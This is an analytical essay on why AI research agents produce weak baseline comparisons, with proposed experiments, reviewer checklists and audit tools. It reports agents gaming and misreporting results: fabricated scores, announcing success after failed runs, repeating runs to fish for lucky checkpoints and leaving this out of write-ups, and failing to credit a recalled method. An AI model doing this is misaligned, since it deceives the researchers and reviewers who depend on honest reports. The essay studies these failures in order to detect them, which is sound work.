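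- Nguyen thought the proposed alarm was either identical to one earlier method or a reduced version of another. If so, the most relevant rival was the method it had copied.
- David Africa, who graded the personality paper, wanted a control in which the model was trained on ordinary instructions, to show how far the weights move under any training at all.

Nobody measured how far, if at all, the rewritten D3M fell short of the original. The agent knew about D3M, could have downloaded the code, and finished with most of its money unspent, so neither ignorance nor lack of resources explains why it rewrote the code instead.

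The personality project also contains a good comparison. After the first blind reviewer scored the paper 3 out of 10, the agent ran the stronger experiments the reviewer had asked for. It later gave a rival way of steering the model the same training budget as its own method. Its method's advantage disappeared, so the agent withdrew its headline claim and acknowledged the result in the final paper. The agent sometimes answered criticism with experiments and accepted an unwelcome result from a fair comparison, but it didn't do so reliably.

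Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A software fault forced the agents to restart 14 times in one project and five in the other, and they lost some of their working memory each time. The fault probably isn't the main explanation, because the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol used different software and ran into most of the same difficulties. The researchers disagree on whether to call the underlying problem poor judgement, lack of creativity or getting stuck on an early idea.

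### Instructions that put the baseline last

The extra instructions that encouraged bolder ideas in *Automating ML for Science* consisted of three "skills", short documents that an agent loads at particular stages of its work. One tells the agent to behave like a "crazy research scientist" who disdains hyperparameter tuning. Another makes it ask itself every hour whether its ideas are still bold enough. The third, the experiment skill, covers the running of experiments and forbids four uses of computing time in the first round:

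- implementing the baseline again;
- running the baseline with several random seeds;
- tuning the baseline's hyperparameters;
- combining several copies of the baseline into an ensemble.

In that setting the ban makes sense. People had already reproduced every baseline, and two reviewers had checked each reproduction. The agent's result was its test score relative to the baseline's fixed score, so rerunning the baseline could not improve the result. But the agent could improve it by tuning the baseline and submitting the tuned version as its own solution. The researchers wanted to discourage this because they had seen agents find one useful change and then spend the rest of the run adjusting settings around it.

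The skills seem to have worked, since the average improvement with all three nearly doubled for both agents tested, to 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.1% for Codex. The paper doesn't test the skills separately, so it's unknown how much the ban contributed.

The same ban is harmful when the purpose is to measure how much a new idea helps. On DART-Eval, the DNA benchmark, Opus with the skills raised the score from 0.544 to 0.598, a gain of 9.9%. In the tuning-only control, the baseline gained 2.7%, which would put it at about 0.559 and reduce Opus's gain to about 7%. On TIDMAD, a benchmark for finding dark-matter signals, the same correction reduces a 30% gain to about 26%. Most of the improvement remains in both cases, but an agent that obeyed the ban throughout could not have found out how much.

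The researchers could make this correction because they ran the control themselves. The danger comes when somebody copies the skill into a project where the agent has to build its own baseline and nobody else checks it. (Other skills give the opposite advice. For example, *experiment-design*, a skill that the GitHub user lingzhi227 published, makes tuning the baseline a stage of its own.)

Bad instructions don't explain every weak comparison, because ResearchArena's guidelines asked for equal tuning and its agents still chose outdated baselines. Agents also sometimes stop following good instructions during a long project. In the shadow evaluations, the agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length early on and later broke them.

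Enforcing instructions may matter as much as how they are worded. In small preliminary experiments, *BAITBENCH* (2026) found that agents cheated less when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and a scaffold that restricted what they could do. The experiments tested these two changes only in combination, and they measured cheating rather than baseline quality. The finding is a reason to test enforced rules for baselines, but it is not yet evidence that such rules work.

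### Whether intent is needed

The same weak baseline can come from carelessness, chasing a score, or a deliberate attempt to inflate the result. The results table looks the same in each case, but the code and logs may differ.

A careless agent is likely to make mistakes in its own method as well as in the baseline. In the world-model project, the baseline was missing rewards, but a line of code also kept the agent's new training objective from reaching the part of the model it was supposed to train. That second error broke the agent's own method, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to make that method look good.

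An agent pursuing a high score should make mistakes that mostly favor its new method. It has a reason to look for a bug that lowers the new method's score, but a bug that lowers the baseline's score makes the result look like a success, so the agent moves on. This involves no deception, and human researchers under pressure to publish behave similarly. Counting the bugs left in the new method and in the baseline over many runs would help distinguish this bias from carelessness.

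An agent inflates its results deliberately only if it knows the baseline is too weak and presents the gain as genuine anyway. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether agents break expectations of honest work in ten categories of task, found that current agents often cheat. It also separates finding an opportunity to cheat from acting on it, and an agent that never notices its baseline is broken hasn't found the opportunity. The agent in the building-energy study is harder to classify because it disclosed the problem with its baseline, but not in the abstract, where most readers would look.

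Overstated results don't prove intent either. Trehan and Chopra's agents repeatedly announced success after experiments that had plainly failed, partly because the agents evaluating the results relied on other agents' summaries and didn't examine the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that models are too optimistic because they are trained to please people, but they didn't test this.

The shadow evaluations are the best evidence that an agent can set up a weak comparison without being dishonest. The researchers read the logs and the code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Both agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One of them still submitted a paper that relied on its own rewrite of a public method.

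Intent does seem likely in some other cases, such as the Kimi Code paper whose code drew random numbers around typed-in scores. It's hard to write that code without knowing that no experiment took place. But that is fabrication, and most weak baselines in this literature are real runs of badly chosen or badly prepared methods. The evidence suggests that these result mainly from poor judgement about what a comparison needs, combined with tasks that reward only the new method. The role of the reward is an inference from how the tasks work, since no study has changed the reward and measured the effect on the baseline.

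### An experiment to separate the causes

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) is a useful model for such a study. It examines whether agents take actions that would give them an advantage. Two of its conditions permit the same action, but the action is useful in only one, so any difference in behaviour between them comes from the action's usefulness and not from permission.

An equivalent experiment for baselines would use tasks on which the experimenters have already tuned an existing method thoroughly, so that they have a good estimate of what it should score. They would withhold that score from the agent and ask it to run the existing method as a baseline and develop a better one. Every run would use the same model, code, data and computing time, and only two parts of the prompt would change.

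The experiment would vary two parts of the agent's instructions, giving nine combinations. The first part concerns the baseline. The agent would be told nothing about tuning it, told to tune it as much as the new method, or told not to tune it, as in the experiment skill. The second part would tell the agent whether its work will be scored on the new method's test result alone, on the reported gain over its own baseline, or on the new method's result plus a bonus for bringing the baseline close to its best achievable score. The main outcome would be the baseline shortfall, and the experimenters would also count the tries each method received.

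A further set of runs, in which the agent's only task is to get the best score it can from the existing method, would show whether it has the skill to set up a strong baseline.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lack of skill or information | A large shortfall everywhere, even when the baseline is the whole task |
| Habit | The same familiar settings whatever the instruction or scoring, although the agent does better when the baseline is the whole task |
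| Poor judgement about what is fair | A smaller shortfall when the instruction requires equal tuning, whatever the scoring |
| Pursuit of a score | A smaller shortfall when the baseline earns a bonus, even without an instruction |
| Deliberate inflation | A larger shortfall when the reported gain counts than when only the new method's result does |

The last row depends on a small difference between two scoring rules. If the agent is scored only on the new method's result, it has a reason to neglect the baseline but gains nothing by weakening it. If it is scored on the reported gain over the baseline, a worse baseline raises its score. A larger shortfall in the baseline under the second rule would still not prove intent, because the agent might have stopped tuning sooner. To show intent, the experimenters would need to find runs in which the agent got a better baseline score than it reported.

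A score described in a prompt may also affect an agent less than the rewards from its training. Even if the score made no difference here, training could still have taught the agent to neglect baselines.

The study would need many runs of each combination, because the same agent's results can vary as much as they did on PFDelta. Using small tasks, such as the chemical-mixture ones that train in minutes, would make that many runs practical.

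Researchers who study why agents set up weak comparisons could bias the results themselves in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can adjust after seeing early results, including the model version, the agent's tools and memory, the order of the instructions and the rules for excluding runs. In a study of weak baselines, they should also fix the baseline's proper score in advance, because changing it later would change every shortfall measured against it.

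## How to check and repair an agent's comparison

A reviewer who has an agent's paper, code and logs can find many baseline faults without running anything. Repeating experiments is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to start with the checks that cost least:

| Check | What it costs | Faults it reveals | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the baseline's score with its published one | Looking up a number | Wrong configuration; too little training | A published score that is itself too low; a missing rival |
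| Confirm from the logs that the baseline ran | Reading a few files | Invented scores; scores copied without saying so | A real run with bad settings |
| Count the configurations tried on each side | Reading all the logs | Unequal tuning | Tuning done before the logs begin; bugs |
| Search for the closest recent rival | A literature search | An outdated or missing baseline | A badly run baseline |
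| Add a simple method | A few short runs | Needless complexity; a badly broken baseline | A stronger and more elaborate rival |
| Re-run both sides with equal budgets | A full search for each method | Undertuning, and how much of the gain it produced | A bug or a wrong choice of method |

An agent can do the same checks on its own work before it writes the paper, when a fault is still cheap to repair.

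### Checks that need no new runs

A published score is only useful for checking a baseline if it comes from the same data split, measure and model size. The reviewer should also decide in advance how large a gap between the two scores to accept. This gap has to be smaller than the reported gain, or a weak baseline could pass the check and still account for the whole improvement.

The published score may also be wrong. An agent that matched the old published error for matrix factorisation on MovieLens would still have a weak baseline. It is safer to look the method up in several papers and use the best result obtained under the same conditions. A baseline that scores well above every published figure also needs an explanation, because test data may have leaked or the split may be easier.

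To confirm that the baseline ran, the reviewer looks for a log, a saved configuration, and a running time that fits the amount of training described in the paper. These records can be false, since the Kimi Code script that drew random numbers around typed-in scores could easily have written a log too. Saved predictions for every test example are better evidence because anyone can recompute the score from them. A reviewer who has only the paper can't make any of these checks, so Zhang and colleagues gave their reviewing agents the code and logs.

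A count of configurations should include every edited version of the new method, even those the agent abandoned. A baseline tried in only one configuration isn't always undertuned. If that one try uses settings the baseline's paper published for the same dataset and model, it benefits from the earlier search behind those settings.

If the logs contain every score, the best-of-n formula gives a rough estimate of how well the new method would have scored with as many tries as the baseline. The estimate can be unfair to the new method, because an agent's early versions are often broken drafts rather than random picks from a range of reasonable settings. It is still a quick check on whether unequal tuning could explain the gain.

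### Filling in the missing rows

A reviewer looking for a rival method the agent omitted should start with papers that cite the baseline and recent papers that report results on the same test data. The agent's own reference list is a worse starting point because the omission may have begun there. Agents tend to give their methods new names, so the reviewer should also search using a plain description of the idea.

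If a competing method's published score is higher than the new method's and the conditions match, that score alone refutes the claim that the new method is the best. If the conditions differ, someone has to run the competing method under the same conditions as the new one. If that is too expensive, the paper can make a narrower claim, such as that the new method improves on a particular older one.

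Adding a simple method also tests the other baselines. If a linear model beats a neural network that normally does much better on the same data, the network is probably misconfigured. But a more complex baseline can beat the linear model comfortably and still be several points below the score it should reach.

### The price of equal tuning

Suppose each trial takes two hours on one graphics processor, or 2 GPU-hours. An agent that runs 40 trials of its new method and one of the baseline uses 41 × 2 = 82 GPU-hours. A fair comparison, with 20 trials of each, uses slightly less compute, at 40 × 2 = 80 GPU-hours.

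| Plan | Tries for the new method | Tries for the baseline | Final repeats of each | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 40 | 1 | None | 82 |
| Equal | 20 | 20 | None | 80 |
| Equal, with repeats | 15 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Unequal, repaired afterwards | 40 | 20 | None | 120 |

Halving the new method's search usually lowers its best score only a little, because later tries tend to add less than early ones. In the earlier example, where scores are spread evenly from 70 to 80, cutting the new method from 40 tries to 20 lowers its expected best score by about 0.2 points. Giving the baseline 20 tries instead of one raises its expected best score by 4.5 points.

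The plan with repeats uses 20 of its 80 GPU-hours to rerun each method's best configuration five times with different random seeds. This shows how much the scores vary and removes the luck involved in picking the best run.

Repairing the comparison later takes more compute. The baseline needs 19 more tries, which take 38 GPU-hours and bring the total to 120. The reviewer can then compare the baseline's 20 tries with the new method's first 20. Using the new method's best 20 would make the comparison unfair again.

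If one method is slower, giving both methods the same number of trials gives them different amounts of computing time. Suppose a trial takes 3 GPU-hours for the new method and 1 for the baseline. Twenty trials of each take 80 GPU-hours, and the new method uses 60 of them. Splitting the 80 hours equally allows about 13 trials of the new method and 40 of the baseline. Equal time is the better choice if the claim is that users with a limited budget should switch. If the claim is only that the new method scores higher once both are well tuned, equal numbers of trials are reasonable, provided there are enough of them.

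Even an equal search is useless if it covers the wrong range. One of Wen and colleagues' well-tuned AdamW runs used a learning rate of 0.008, so a search between 0.0001 and 0.001 would have missed that value however many tries it had. If the best value is at the edge of the range, the range should probably be wider. Tuning would not have fixed the DeepSpeed bug, because no hyperparameter controlled it.

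### When someone else supplies the baseline

An agent that neglected its baseline may neglect these checks as well. A stronger remedy is for other people to choose the baseline, run it and lock its score before the agent starts, as Agent4Sci did with its verified reproductions. The agent then can't raise its reported gain by running the baseline badly.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built such a test from five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and baselines but removed its proposed method. The agent had to devise its own method and beat the strongest baseline.

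Before using the tasks, the researchers put each removed method back and checked that it came close to its published score. This check covers the data, scoring code and software libraries, but not the settings of every baseline. The baseline scores come from the original papers, which were promoting a rival method and may not have fully tuned the baselines.

An agent running on GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per attempt. It beat the baseline in 1 of 15 attempts. Three of the 15 produced no valid score on the main part of the task, which leaves 1 success in 12 comparable attempts. Weak baselines would have been easier to beat, so they can't explain the 14 failures.

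The one success, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series, was partial. On one of the task's two measures, the agent scored 0.589 and the baseline 0.448, a 31% gain. On the other, the agent scored 0.525 and the baseline 0.573, an 8% loss. The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of these two changes.

An agent's score can look close to the human result even when it is worse than the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues also express each score as a fraction of the removed method's. On a task about learning several things in sequence, the agent's best run had an accuracy of 80.4 and the removed method 88.0, so the agent reached 91% of the human result. The baseline was already at 86.8, or 99% of the human result, so the agent would have scored higher by changing nothing.

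Continuing the best run on each task for another 12 hours did not improve the results. The researchers also told the agent the central idea of the removed method, but it still did worse than the baseline on the sequence-learning task. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All of these models are now old, but *MLS-Bench*, which has 140 tasks where agents try to improve one component of a machine-learning system, also found that agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and that tuning was easier for them than inventing methods.

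### Measuring against a human gain

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, which the research organisation Epoch AI ran with newer models and a much larger budget. The agents had to invent a way of training a language model that beat a strong existing method. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

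The result is a share of the human improvement:

share = (agent's score − baseline's score) / (SDPO's score − baseline's score)

A weak baseline would inflate this share for any agent that falls short of SDPO, even though both methods are compared with the same baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline scores 50, SDPO 60 and the agent 51.5. The agent's share is then 15%. If better tuning raised the baseline to 51, the share would fall to about 6%.

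Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably. At similar training times, the part of the method that the task allowed achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents' write-ups were misleading. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

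This inflates the new method's score, so fixing the baseline does not prevent it. The remedy is to rerun the submitted method from the start several times and average the results. Counting the runs in the logs would also have revealed the problem, if the reviewer counted repeats as tries.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, so the 15% may depend as much on SDPO as on the agents. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier.

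### How a fixed baseline ages

An agent can't weaken a fixed baseline, but the baseline can still become outdated. *FML-bench* gives agents 18 fixed baselines, many of which date from 2017 to 2021. An agent that improves on one of these may only have matched newer existing methods.

Some of these baselines were easy to beat from the start. In a task about fair predictions, the baseline is ordinary logistic regression, which does nothing to promote fairness. The baseline's rate of favourable predictions differs by 0.173 between two groups of people, and two of the six agents removed that difference in every run. This shows that they could apply a fairness method, but the comparison includes no other fairness method to test theirs against.

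Another task is to make a language model forget certain texts. Its baseline is so far from the goal that the agents closed between 79% and 97% of the gap. This task accounts for about a quarter of the two leading agents' average improvement. Without it, the tree-searching agent averages 0.149 and the simple greedy agent averages 0.150, which reverses their order but still leaves them tied.

Benchmark maintainers can replace old baselines, but results from before and after the change are then no longer comparable. The NanoGPT speedrun deals with this by making the current record the baseline that every new entry has to beat. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

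A program that finished in 3 minutes would be 15 times as fast as the original code but would take more than twice as long as the record. An agent that compared it only with the original code could report a large speedup for a method that was much slower than the record.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, each together with a person. It is unknown how many attempts failed first or how much computing they used, so a success rate can't be calculated from these records. One of the agents discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, even though dozens of people had been competing to improve that code.

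Beating the record proves that the new code is faster, but the speedup may not come from a new idea. One record came from upgrading PyTorch, and another gained 30% by adopting a feature that PyTorch had just added. A researcher who wants to credit a new idea with a speedup still has to separate its effect from the effects of such changes.

Fixed tests also become outdated because newer models may have learned the answers. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score on InnovationEval by partly rebuilding SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It never mentioned SDPO in connection with its method, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Garikaparthi and colleagues blocked 160 web addresses related to their five papers. This keeps an agent from looking up the solution during a run, but it doesn't prevent a later model from using what it learned in training.

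### Results on different scales

These four tests seem to disagree about how often agents improve on existing work, but they measure different things.

| Test | Baseline | Reported result | What happens to a result worse than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym | The strongest method supplied with the task | Share of attempts that beat it | It counts as a failure |
| InnovationEval | One strong existing training method | Share of a human method's gain | It shows no gain |
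| FML-bench | One established method per task | Average gain, mostly as a share of the possible range | It counts as zero |
| NanoGPT speedrun | The current record | Training time | It never enters the record |

Counting losses as zero biases the average improvement upward. Suppose an agent's changes have no real effect, and random variation gives it +0.03, −0.03 and 0 in three runs. The true average is zero, but *FML-bench* would report 0.01. This hardly matters for the large gains, but the average improvements on some of its tasks are about that small.

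The tests also use different models and time limits, and some have baselines that are harder to beat. So the same agent could have a positive average on FML-bench, beat no baselines in ResearchGym and never set a speedrun record. To compare the tests fairly, someone would have to run the same agent on all of them with similar budgets and publish its raw scores next to the baselines'.

Holding conditions equal can also weaken a baseline that is itself an agent. For a fair comparison, *FML-bench* removed each agent's own code editor and other tools such as literature search, which may have lowered their scores. After studying how the six agents had done, the researchers designed a seventh, which starts with greedy search and branches out when progress stops. It averaged 0.208, ahead of the previous best of 0.193. Since its design drew on results from the same 18 tasks, a convincing test would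 need new tasks.

### What automated checks can notice

Several tools now compare agents' papers with the files behind them. *Beyond the Text* presents ReAgent, which extracts a paper's claims, looks for the matching code and reruns the experiments. The faults it lists include typed-in results, methods without code, invented datasets, hyperparameters that differ from those in the paper, and leaked test labels. A baseline with a score but no code should show up as a missing implementation.

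The list has no entry for a competing method that the paper never mentions or a baseline that the agent barely tuned. Rerunning the experiments doesn't help with either. If an agent used a bad learning rate and reported it honestly, ReAgent will get the same low score and record a match. ReAgent may repair file paths and software environments but not change the method. That rule is sensible for an audit, but it prevents ReAgent from measuring how well the baseline would do with better settings.

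*Beyond fabrication* introduces a program that searches the agent's result files for each number in a paper, then uses the surrounding words to check whether the matching file describes the right experiment. The second step is essential because, in the papers studied, about four in five unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files. A program that only looked for the value would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong experiment.

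The program certified 85 numbers, and human annotators could trace 78 of them to the right source. Those 85 were only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others were traceable too, so an uncertified number isn't necessarily wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the correct numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

Such a program could help when a baseline score comes from a shorter run or another dataset. But *Beyond fabrication* states that a certificate doesn't show that the experiment was sound. For example, an undertuned baseline's score accurately records a real run, but the reviewer needs the baseline's proper score, P, which isn't in any of the agent's files because nobody has measured it.

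A language model that reviews the whole paper has a better chance of noticing that something is missing, as the AI reviewers at Agents4Science did, but ShapleyPipe shows that it can't be relied on. No one has measured how often reviewers detect missing or undertuned baselines. Researchers could do so by taking papers with good comparisons, removing the strongest competing method or replacing a tuned baseline with an untuned one, and counting how often reviewers object.

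Even a verdict on false numbers depends on the judge. *Beyond fabrication* had a second model review 30 submissions with the same instructions, and that model passed twice as many as the original judge did. Both judges ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order, so they differed mainly in strictness.

Audit agents work with a human reviewer instead of replacing one. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of every action. A separate audit agent can search these records, answer a scientist's questions, reproduce a result or continue the work from an earlier point. In one project, the audit agents found that test data had been used during model development. The researchers identified the round where this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint, fixed the problem and repeated the work.

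In a test with deliberately corrupted claims, an auditor working alone scored 96.5% on a combined measure of recall (the share of errors it found) and precision (the share of its reported errors that were real). In a study with human reviewers, those with an audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who worked by hand. Part of that advantage may come from better access to the records, because the reviewers working by hand had only the paper and the code.

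These results don't show that audit agents would notice a missing baseline, because it doesn't conflict with anything in the records the way a corrupted claim does. Audit agents may be more useful for an undertuned baseline. They can run new analyses from a saved checkpoint, so a scientist who doubts a comparison can ask for twenty more tries of the baseline and see whether the gain remains. Queen and colleagues don't report testing this, and the scientist would still have to think to ask.
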